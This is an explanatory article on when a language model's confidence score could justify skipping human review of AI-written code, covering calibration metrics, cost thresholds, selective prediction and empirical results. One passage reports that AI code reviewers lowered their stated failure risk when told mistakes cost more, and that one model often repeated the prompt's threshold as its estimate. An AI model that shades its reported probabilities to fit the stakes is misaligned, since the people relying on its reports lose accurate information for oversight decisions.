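# When can a model's confidence score replace human review of AI-assisted engineering work?

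## What is a confidence score, and what makes it calibrated?

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates the chance that a particular output of an AI system is correct. In software engineering, the output is typically a piece of code. Language models now write code faster than people can read it, so a team could use the scores to focus its reading time on the code most likely to be wrong. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy of this kind, in which developers would look over high-scoring code quickly and accept it, read code with middling scores more carefully, and reject low-scoring code or change the prompt that produced it.

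The code usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. A programmer submits the change with a description, automated tests run on it, and one or more colleagues read it, comment and ask for revisions until somebody merges it or the programmer gives up. Increasingly, the submitter is a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of pull requests per developer at Meta, where engineers call them diffs, rose 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. The paper attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents.

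Spiess and colleagues still have a person glance at the high-scoring code. A gate, which is a rule that decides whether a change may proceed or must go to a human, can instead let some changes through unread. The gate's coverage is the share of changes that go through unread.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes code as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it assigns a probability to each token as it goes. The cheapest scores combine those probabilities. For a program of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, Spiess and colleagues compute the average and the product:

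$$p_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad p_{\text{tot}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as code gets longer, whether or not the longer code is worse: 200 tokens at 0.99 each give 0.13. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for length with the geometric mean, $p_{\text{tot}}^{1/n}$, which brings the same program back to 0.99. However, one doubtful token barely changes an average. If 199 tokens have probability 0.99 and one has 0.10, the arithmetic mean is still 0.986, even though that one token may be the comparison sign on which the whole function depends. Using the lowest token probability as the score catches that case. As a compromise, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes averaging only the K least probable tokens.

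All of these formulas measure how likely a piece of text is, so a common mistake can receive a high score. In an example from Spiess and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote a line of code to clear jobs from a list. The line contains a known bug, but its tokens had an average probability of 91%.

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. The model rereads the task and its own code, then writes a number or picks a step on a scale. Bouchard and colleagues use six steps from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Asking works with any commercial model because it needs only the model's text output. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested the method on three sets of factual questions and found that chat models' stated numbers typically matched accuracy better than the models' own probabilities did. The questions covered trivia and science, not code. The stated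 number is also generated text, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that models tend to produce high, round numbers.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show a model a question with its own proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true". It applies to the claim that the answer is correct rather than to the answer's wording. Models are worse at judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere, because they tend to rate their own samples as plausible. A model may also spread its probability over several spellings and stray tokens, so for code, Spiess and colleagues also compute the probability of "True" as a share of the total for "True" and "False" alone.

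Agreement among repeated samples takes more computing. The model writes $m$ further programs for the same prompt, and the score is the fraction that behave like the original program $y$:

$$\text{agreement}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\,y \equiv \tilde{y}_j\,]$$

Here $\tilde{y}_j$ is the $j$-th extra program, and the bracket equals 1 if the two programs are equivalent and 0 if not. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) argues that a large group is evidence of correctness, because correct programs can be written in many ways but behave identically, so they fall into one group. The argument is weakest when a model misreads the task in the same way every time, because the resulting incorrect programs also agree with each other.

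No procedure can determine equivalence for every pair of programs, so researchers approximate it. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) runs the programs on the same test inputs and groups those whose outputs match on every input. Bouchard and colleagues instead ask a language model whether two programs would return the same outputs for all valid inputs. They also compute the entropy of the resulting groups, which measures how scattered the samples are, and rescale it so that confidence is 1 when all samples fall into one group and 0 when they all differ. Each score in their method requires ten extra generations plus the comparisons.

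A second model can do the judging. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a verifier to read the complete record of a coding agent's run and to answer YES if the agent had solved the task and NO if it had not. Test results supplied the right answers for training. The score is the YES probability as a share of the two,

$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

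where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to each word. If it gives 0.6 to YES and 0.2 to NO, the agent's run scores 0.75.

### Risk scores

Companies also compute risk scores, which look like confidence scores but estimate the chance that a change will do harm once it is live. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali et al., 2024) describes Meta's Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a diff (a code change) is to cause a severe fault that reaches users. The production model at the time was a logistic regression (a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes) that used about a dozen facts about the change, including how many files it modified, how much experience the author had with that code, and whether earlier changes to the same files had caused incidents. The formula did not consider what the code does, so it could flag a change that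 only added comments to a file with a history of incidents.

Newer risk models read the code itself. *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source tool, combines the code with the author's description of the change and the older metrics. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, whose examples of risky changes come from engineers' reports on what caused each outage. A risk score, like a confidence score, may therefore come from a language model.

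The two predict different events. Code can do exactly what the task asked and still take down a service, and *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) lists subtle interactions, incomplete validation and misconfiguration among the reasons. A wrong patch does no harm if it changes a script that nobody runs.

The units can differ too. Meta expresses its risk score as a percentile, so a threshold of P20 admits the 20% of diffs with the lowest risk scores but doesn't indicate how many of those will fail. In the automated review system that Adams and colleagues describe, a separate AI reviewer must also report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 before it can accept a diff. An 8 can be read as an 80% chance only if someone has compared past ratings with outcomes.

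### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between the score and the outcomes in such a comparison. A score is calibrated if, among all the outputs that receive the score $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out correct:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in use}$$

If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. For code, someone must first decide what counts as correct. Researchers usually settle for code that passes its tests, though tests can miss faults, and some pass or fail depending on the state of the network. The same score can be calibrated under one standard and overconfident under another. Spiess and colleagues found that about 33% of one set of lines completed by GPT-3.5 passed all tests, and about 24% matched the original line exactly. A score of 0.33 for every line would therefore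 be calibrated if correct means passing the tests, but overconfident if it means an exact match.

That flat score also exposes a gap in the definition. A scorer that gives every output the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, as Lin and colleagues point out, yet it offers no help in deciding which outputs to check. For that a score needs discrimination, the ability to rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output $i$ scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect output $j$, with a tie counting as half:

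$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_i = s_j)$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged but makes calibrated scores too low. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt for P(True) mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ outputs into bins $S_1, \dots, S_M$ by score, takes the gap in each bin between the fraction correct and the average score, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

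$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{|S_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(S_k) - \text{average score}(S_k)\,\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, but the number is hard to read alone because it depends on how often the model succeeds. A scorer that always gives the success rate $b$ gets $B_{\text{ref}} = b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right nine times in ten. The skill score measures the improvement over that uninformative scorer:

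$$\text{Skill} = \frac{B_{\text{ref}} - B}{B_{\text{ref}}}$$

A value of zero means the confidence score predicts no better than the success rate does, 1 is perfect, and a negative value means a team would do better to ignore the confidence score and use the success rate. Good forecasts can have small values. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the journalism site 538 scored about 0.13 on World Cup matches.

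### A hundred patches

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 70 of them are correct. Scorer A gives 0.7 to every patch. Scorer B gives 0.9 to 50 patches, of which 45 are correct, and 0.5 to the other 50, of which 25 are correct. Scorer C sorts the patches into the same two groups as B but gives 0.99 to the first group and 0.8 to the second.

| Scorer | Scores | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
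| A | 0.7 for all | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.195 | 0.219 | −0.04 | 0.74 |

B's AUROC is calculated from the 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a correct patch with an incorrect one. The correct patch scores higher in 1,125 pairs and ties in 850. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 0.74. C puts the patches in the same order, so it has the same AUROC. C's ECE is the average of two gaps, 0.99 against 0.90 and 0.80 against 0.50.

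With A, a gate passes all 100 patches, 30 of them faulty, if the threshold is 0.7 or lower, and none if it is higher. With B, a threshold of 0.9 passes 50 patches, 5 of them faulty, and reviewers can spend their time on the other 50, half of which are faulty. The same threshold on C passes the same 50 patches, but a team that took the 0.99 score at face value would expect an average of 0.5 faulty patches among them, when there are 5. If the team set the threshold at 0.8, intending to accept at most a one-in-five chance of error on any patch, the gate would pass all 100 patches.

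C's Brier score is slightly worse than A's, even though C ranks the patches far better. The reason shows in a decomposition that Lin and colleagues take from Murphy's work of 1973:

$$B = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + b(1-b)$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and accuracy in each group, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall 70%. B and C both have a resolution of 0.04, which lowers B's Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. C's inflated scores add 0.049, which more than cancels the same reduction. Because a model that ranks its answers usefully can still get a poor Brier score, it is worth reading the Brier score alongside AUROC.

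ECE can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a scorer has B's two numbers swapped, giving 0.5 to the good group and 0.9 to the bad one. With two bins, its ECE is 0.4. With one bin over all 100 patches, its ECE is 0, because the average score and the overall accuracy are both 0.7. A single bin is an extreme case, but errors can cancel in the same way inside any wide bin, and there is no standard way to choose bins. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions into ten bins, while Spiess and colleagues divide the scale into ten equal widths.

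*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) tested a score close to Scorer A, an agreement score that gives the same number to every program written for a prompt. Its ECE was near zero, but it could not separate the secure programs from the insecure ones written for the same prompt. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that looked equally good at picking the best of an agent's several attempts at a task, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%. But their AUROCs differed by 0.095, and one had about a third of the other's calibration error. These differences matter for a gate because it applies one threshold to every task, while picking the best attempt only requires a sensible order within one task. With the worse verifier, the scores of solved and unsolved runs overlapped too much for any threshold to work well.

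Recalibration, which adjusts scores using outputs whose correctness is already known, can repair C. A team that reviewed the 100 patches would learn to read C's 0.99 as 0.9 and its 0.8 as 0.5, which are the scores B gives. Recalibration can't improve A, because A gives every patch the same score. The scores would still be identical after any adjustment, so the team couldn't use them to separate the 30 faulty patches from the rest.

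## How high must a score be before skipping review pays?

Reviewing a change costs money, and so does releasing a faulty one. Whether to skip the review depends on four quantities: the true chance $p$ that the change is correct, the cost $C$ of a review, the share $d$ of defects that a reviewer catches, and the loss $L$ from a defect that escapes. If a team skips the review, its expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If it pays for the review, it still loses $L$ whenever the reviewer misses a defect, so its expected cost is $C + (1-p)(1-d)L$. Skipping is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

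$$(1-p)\,d\,L < C \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{C}{dL}$$

The left side of the first inequality is the loss a review would prevent on average, and the right side is the cost of the review.

Weather forecasting has long used a simpler version of this rule. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces it to Ångström in 1922. Someone who faces a chance of ice on a road can pay $C$ for protection or risk losing $L$. If protection always works, $d$ is 1, and protection is worth buying when the chance of ice exceeds $C/L$. Code review needs $d$ because reviewers miss some errors.

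Suppose a review costs \$100 and catches half of all defects. If an escaped defect costs \$2,000, reviewing a faulty change saves \$1,000 on average, so skipping review pays only if fewer than one change in ten is faulty, which means $p$ must be above 0.90. If an escaped defect costs \$1 million, skipping review pays only if fewer than one change in 5,000 is faulty, so $p$ must be above 0.9998.

A score of 0.95 would therefore justify skipping review for the first change but not for the second. The confidence score estimates $p$ and contains no information about $L$, which depends on what the change can damage. An edit to an internal dashboard and an edit to payment code can be equally likely to be correct, even though an error in the payment code could do more damage. A risk score partly addresses this by estimating the chance of a harmful fault, but a team still has to decide how much harm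 it is willing to risk. A company that uses a single cut-off for every change in effect assumes that all its changes can do the same damage.

### Putting numbers into the rule

Herbold's *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) gives a fuller model of the same trade-off for tools that predict which files contain bugs. His $L$ includes lost revenue, contract penalties and the work of shipping a patch, but not the basic cost of fixing the bug, which the team pays whether a reviewer or a customer finds it. He also points out that only the ratio of $L$ to $C$ matters, so a team doesn't need to know the two separately. If $d$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.90 when an escaped defect costs 20 times as much as a review, and 0.9998 when it costs 10,000 times as much.

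The threshold is lower when reviewers catch fewer defects. In the \$2,000 case, it falls to 0.80 if they catch a quarter of defects and to zero if they catch one in twenty. At one in twenty, reviewing a change that is certain to be faulty prevents only \$100 of loss on average, which is no more than the review costs.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review is already no longer worth its cost. According to the paper, developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and fewer defects remain for a human to find as AI agents check more of the code. Under the rule, this would mean that $(1-p)d$, the share of reviews that catch a defect, has fallen below $C/L$, which is one in 20 in the \$2,000 case and one in 10,000 in the \$1 million case. The claim could easily be true of a company's routine changes but false of changes to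 its payment system.

The rule also applies to AI reviewers, whose $C$ is tiny. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on patches that looked right but were wrong. Haiku, one of the smaller models, cost less than a cent per review even at a high effort setting. At that price, the reviewer is worth running on almost any change, unless its false alarms take too much of engineers' time. But the study found no setting at which the reviewer was a strong gate against such patches, and it recommends AI review as a complement to tests. A team would still have to work out $p$ for the changes that pass AI review, then decide whether a human should read them.

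A team can review a change, accept it unread, or send it back to the agent unread. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) analyze a similar three-way choice in medicine in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, deriving two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The physician withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further testing above the upper one, and tests only in between, where the result could change the decision. Human review is the equivalent of the test for code, and the policy that Spiess and colleagues describe has the same three parts.

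### What overconfidence costs

The $p$ in the rule is the true chance that the change is correct, but a team has only the score to estimate it. Suppose a change scores 0.95 and an escaped defect costs \$2,000. If the score is accurate, skipping the review saves \$100 and adds \$50 in expected losses (0.05 × 0.5 × \$2,000). But if only 75% of the changes with that score are correct, skipping the review saves the same \$100 and adds \$250 in expected losses.

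An underconfident score does less damage than an overconfident one. It wastes at most \$100 per change by sending good changes to review, while an overconfident score can lose up to \$900 per change by letting bad ones skip it (the \$1,000 that a review would have saved, minus its \$100 price).

At high stakes, even a tiny error in the score matters. In the \$1 million case, suppose that changes with a score of 0.9999 are correct 99.9% of the time. Skipping their review saves \$100 but adds \$500 in expected losses. The gap between score and accuracy is only 0.0009, which would count as excellent calibration in almost any evaluation. Expected calibration error, averaged over the whole scale, therefore helps little in judging whether the highest scores are safe to use.

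Telling a model what is at stake can change the probability it reports, even when the evidence stays the same. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI reviewers for the chance that a patch would fail its tests and for a decision to accept or reject it. The two versions of the prompt differed only in the lines that gave the cost of accepting a bad patch and the threshold that followed from it. The patch and the evidence were the same, so the probability should not have changed. When the stated cost rose from one to ten times the cost of rejecting a good patch, the reported probability moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average.

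Some of that movement was noise, because the answers also varied when the prompt stayed the same. After the researchers subtracted this variation, 3.8 to 6.8 points remained for three of the reviewers, with no clear effect for the fourth, DeepSeek. The direction of the change is more worrying than its size, because in a matched comparison three of the four reviewers reported a lower risk of failure when a mistake cost more. Mistral's model often gave the threshold printed in the prompt as its own estimate.

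All four reviewers' decisions under the high-cost prompt lost more than rejecting every patch would have. Taking the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and applying the high-cost threshold in ordinary code reduced the losses for all four, roughly to the level of rejecting everything. So a team should ask for the probability without mentioning costs, then use the costs to set the threshold.

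### Coverage against error rate

Even with accurate scores, a team has to choose how many changes to let through, and a stricter threshold means more reviewing. Researchers in pattern recognition studied this problem long before language models existed. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a system that can decline to classify an input, and related its error rate to how often it declines. The field is now called selective prediction. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set coverage against risk, the average loss on the accepted cases. Let $g$ be 1 if the system accepts a case and 0 if it declines, and let $\ell$ be the loss from its answer, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise in the simplest version. Then

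$$\text{risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell\, g]}{\mathbb{E}[g]}$$

The denominator is the coverage, and in the simplest version risk is the error rate among accepted cases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and, if the score ranks cases well, also raises the error rate.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured the trade-off on networks that classify photographs. The first two columns below give its results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The third column is calculated from those results, and the fourth applies the costs of the \$2,000 case as if each image were a code change.

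| Coverage | Error rate, all accepted | Error rate, cases added since the row above | Net saving per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 0.9% | – | \$7,133 |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 8.8% | \$7,205 |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 21.6% | \$6,626 |
| 93.2% | 3.8% | 34.1% | \$5,777 |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 40.4% | \$4,932 |
| 97.8% | 5.7% | 49.6% | \$4,188 |

In the \$2,000 case, skipping review pays as long as the failure rate is below 10%. The average error rate is below 10% in every row, and the network gets only about 6.5% of all images wrong, so a team that looked only at averages would stop reviewing altogether. It would save about \$3,500 per 100 changes, half of what it would save by skipping review only up to about 85% coverage. Beyond that point, the newly accepted cases fail too often: each one added between 84.7% and 89.7% coverage saves \$100 but adds \$216 in expected losses. The average stays below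 10% because it includes the many good cases already accepted.

The break-even test therefore applies to the changes just above the threshold, since raising the threshold slightly would send those to review. Herbold's condition for beating reviewing everything is a sum over all the skipped code, so a gate can meet it even when its threshold is far too low. Every row of the table would satisfy this condition.

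Geifman and El-Yaniv note that their method needs only a score that ranks cases in a sensible order, because it chooses the threshold using cases whose outcomes are known. A team could do the same by measuring how often changes that score just above a proposed cut-off fail, whatever number the model gives them.

Some researchers avoid putting a price on errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts Chow's approach, which minimises expected cost, with one that maximises coverage while keeping the error rate among accepted cases under a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer the second because costs are often hard to set, as when a car's autopilot hands control back to the driver. Their method comes with a statistical guarantee on the error rate, which a later section covers. But a target still implies a price. A team that allowed 5% errors in the table would go to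 96% coverage, where the last cases it accepted fail about 40% of the time. That would make sense only if an escaped defect cost about \$500, so a team that thinks the figure is \$2,000 has set its target too loose.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data, which worked better on remote-sensing images. A software team might try separate thresholds for different programming languages or kinds of task if a model is more overconfident on some than on others.

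There may also be no useful threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that even when a perfect classifier exists, a system that must make no errors may have to decline every case. Kudum and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with code patches. They recalibrated the reviewers' scores, combined them with a second model's score, and applied the costs of mistakes in code. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, this system accepted 58–68% of patches. When accepting a bad patch cost ten times as much as rejecting a good one, a patch needed about a 91% chance of passing to be accepted, and the system accepted none.

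That requirement is almost the same as the 0.90 in the \$2,000 case, which is not an extreme case. But half of the patches in the experiment were faulty by design, and the reviewers could not run any code. With a lower failure rate or better evidence, more patches would probably meet the requirement.

### How many cases would verify a threshold

A team that wants to rely on a threshold needs evidence that changes above it fail as rarely as the rule requires. Suppose it checks $n$ independent changes and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were $q$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

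$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming zero mortality for new keyhole operations because no patient in their series had died. The formula, which the paper credits to Hanley, gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval and works well for more than about 30 cases. Applying it to the thresholds in this section, again with $C$ at \$100 and $d$ at 0.5, gives the following numbers.

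| Loss from an escaped defect | Threshold for $p$ | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| \$2,000 | 0.90 | 30 |
| \$20,000 | 0.99 | 300 |
| \$200,000 | 0.999 | 3,000 |
| \$1 million | 0.9998 | 15,000 |

Any team can check 30 changes, but checking 15,000 at \$100 each would cost \$1.5 million. The tolerable failure rate is even lower for software that lives depend on, so the number of checks needed rises proportionally.

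These numbers also apply only if no case fails. With one failure, the team would need 46 cases for the first row and nearly 24,000 for the last. A good gate will often fail the test by bad luck. If the true failure rate in the last row were one in 10,000, half of what the rule allows, the chance of 15,000 cases in a row without a failure would be only 22%.

The cases also have to include changes with scores just above the threshold. Thirty clean changes with scores around 0.99 don't support a threshold of 0.90, because changes just above 0.90 may fail much more often. The cases have to be independent as well. If a model misunderstands a library, it may repeat the mistake in every change that uses it, so a hundred changes from one project may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, in which case the old cases would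 be weak evidence of its reliability.

To apply the rule, a team needs to estimate only $(1-p)d$, the share of reviews that catch a defect. It can do this from its own review records without knowing $d$. Estimating $p$ separately would require knowing whether each change was really correct, and a clean review is weaker evidence of that if reviews catch only half of all defects. In the \$2,000 case, the share has to be below 5%, which takes about 60 clean reviews to show. In the \$1 million case, it has to be below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000.

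A 95% bound is cautious, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire when calculating costs. After 30 clean cases, the bound is 10%, but the failure rate is probably much lower. If the team initially considered every failure rate equally likely, its estimate would now be about 3%, and skipping review would already pay in the \$2,000 case.

The paper recommends basing the starting assumption on whatever information is available, because different ways of assuming no prior knowledge can lead to conflicting advice. For example, after 4,000 clean cases in the \$1 million scenario, the same starting assumption gives an expected loss of about \$125 per skipped review, while another common one, the Jeffreys prior, gives about \$62. A \$100 review is therefore worth doing under the first assumption but not under the second.

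### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats $d$ as a constant, but reviewers catch some defects more easily than others. A later section covers how many they catch in practice. Herbold's model assumes that a check stops a bug only if it succeeds in every file the bug affects. In 15 open-source projects, the average bug touched between one and about five files, depending on the project. If a check succeeds in each file 80% of the time, it stops 80% of the bugs confined to one file but only 33% of those spread over five. Under the same assumption, a gate that skips any affected file misses the bug.

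Losses are even harder to estimate. Herbold knew of no general evidence on what defects cost after release, beyond anecdotes suggesting that some are extremely expensive and others cheap, so he used an average for each project. A few very expensive defects can dominate such an average. If one escaped defect in 1,000 costs \$1 million and the rest cost \$1,000 each, the average is about \$2,000 and the threshold is 0.90. But a team that reviewed 100 past defects would have a 90% chance of seeing no \$1 million defect. In that case, it would estimate the loss at \$1,000 and set the threshold at 0.80.

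Review costs more than the reviewer's time because it also delays the change. If the delay costs another \$50, the threshold in the \$2,000 case drops from 0.90 to 0.85. Other benefits of review raise the threshold. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites Bacchelli and Bird's finding that review also spreads knowledge through a team, keeps its members aware of each other's work and turns up better solutions. A team can subtract the value of these benefits from $C$. If delay costs nothing, the threshold is 0.94 when the benefits are worth \$40 per review, and no score justifies skipping review when they are worth \$100 or more.

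## Do models' scores match whether generated code is correct and secure?

Confidence scores are easiest to test on short outputs that a computer can check, such as one line of code or one function. Spiess and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task. In line completion, a model fills in a missing line in one of 1,988 functions from 50 popular open-source Python projects. In function synthesis, it writes a small function from a description, with 164 problems from the HumanEval benchmark and 880 from the MBPP benchmark. In program repair, it rewrites one faulty line, with 120 bugs from the Defects4J collection and 3,000 from ManySStuBs4J.

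The models were GPT-3.5 and Codex, both from OpenAI, and CodeGen2, a smaller open model. Code counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with it. ManySStuBs4J has no tests, so a repair in that dataset had to match the original programmer's fix exactly. CodeGen2 repaired almost nothing, and the researchers left it out of the repair results.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of each score for GPT-3.5, before any adjustment. The last row shows how often the model was right.

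| Score | Line completion | HumanEval | MBPP | Defects4J | ManySStuBs4J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Stated number | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "True" as a share of "True" and "False" | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
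| *Success rate* | *33%* | *65%* | *72%* | *19%* | *20%* |

Across all three models, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the two token-probability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. A team would almost always have done better to ignore the scores and use the overall success rate as its estimate for every output. Even the best method had a skill score of only about 0.05, where 0 means no better than using the success rate.

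The average token probability is high for nearly all code, so its calibration error depends mostly on how often the model succeeds. The error is lowest on MBPP, where GPT-3.5 usually succeeds, and highest on Defects4J, where it usually fails. Even on MBPP, the average token probability had an AUROC of only 0.56, barely better than guessing. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 0.9 passed their tests, so a team that accepted them without review, expecting at most 10% to be wrong, would have accepted failures almost half the time.

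The product of the token probabilities is too low on whole functions, because it shrinks as the code gets longer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HumanEval was 0.63, close to the 0.65 that would result from giving every function a score of zero.

### Why likely code can be wrong

Spiess and colleagues found that token probabilities predict whether generated code matches the programmer's text better than they predict whether it passes tests. Models like Codex are well calibrated on whether the next token matches the one the programmer wrote. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability that the model assigns to a whole line. When the researchers counted a completed line as correct only if it matched the original exactly, this product had a skill score of 0.38 to 0.43 after rescaling, depending on the model. When they counted the same lines as correct if they passed the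 tests, the score fell to between 0.07 and 0.09.

Testing generated code and comparing it with the original often give different results. About half of GPT-3.5's lines that passed the tests differed from the original, so the model could assign a low probability to a line that works. About 7% of the lines that matched the original failed because the tests were unreliable, and no score could predict those failures from the code.

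A model can also assign a high probability to code that contains a common mistake. The paper cites earlier research in which models reproduced the old, buggy version of a line even though their training data included the fix. In the repair task, CodeGen2 often copied the faulty line it was supposed to change. The copy is easy to predict because the line is already in the prompt, but it is certain to be wrong because it leaves the bug in place.

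### Rescaling, reflection and examples

Spiess and colleagues tried three remedies. The first, Platt scaling, fits a curve that turns each raw score $s$ into a new one using outputs whose correctness is known:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln s + b)}}$$

The number $a$ controls how strongly the new score follows the old one, and $b$ shifts all the scores up or down. The researchers fitted the curve on four fifths of the data and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had applied it to every fifth.

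Rescaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but much of that improvement doesn't help identify which outputs are correct. If a score has no relation to correctness, the best fit sets $a$ near zero and gives every output a score close to the overall success rate, which the paper calls "bucket collapse". This happened to GPT-3.5's stated confidence in completed lines, which had a skill score of 0.00 after rescaling. Token probabilities kept some information, with skill scores of 0.08 for GPT-3.5's completed lines and 0.15 for its HumanEval functions. For repairs, no rescaled confidence measure had a skill score above 0.05.

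Rescaling could take more than 64 checked outputs to start helping, and it improved with hundreds. The checked outputs also have to come from similar work. A curve fitted on HumanEval worked nearly as well on MBPP, and vice versa, with the average skill score falling from 0.14 to 0.12. But when the researchers fitted a curve for the product of token probabilities on line completion and used it on functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28. The curve transferred badly because functions are much longer than lines, and GPT-3.5 gets about two thirds of the functions right but only a third of the lines.

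The second remedy was to show the model its own code and ask for a judgment. The number the model stated was close to useless, with AUROCs for GPT-3.5 between 0.43 and 0.60. The probability it assigned to "True" was better for functions, where the AUROC was above 0.7, but the AUROC was only about 0.54 for completed lines. On ManySStuBs4J, this probability had an ECE of 0.04 but an AUROC of 0.54, so the scores were near the right average but did little to distinguish correct repairs from incorrect ones.

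The third remedy was to add five earlier completions to the prompt, each marked correct or incorrect, before asking GPT-3.5 to judge a new line. Random examples made the raw scores worse, but examples similar to the new line, found with a standard keyword-search formula, raised the skill score from −0.15 to 0.08. Adding rescaling raised it to 0.15, with an ECE of 0.02, whereas rescaling without examples gave a skill score of 0. This was the best result for line completion. A company could collect such examples by logging which past completions passed their tests.

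### Newer models

The study appeared at the ICSE conference in 2025, but its models date from 2021 to 2023. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected stated confidence from four much newer models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competition-style programming problems with unit tests. The fourth column below, calculated from the success rates, shows the ECE each model would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence in every program.

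| Model | Problems solved | ECE | ECE if always 100% sure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.257 | 0.29 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 0.167 | 0.19 | 0.736 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% | 0.109 | 0.11 | 0.587 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 0.055 | 0.15 | 0.789 |

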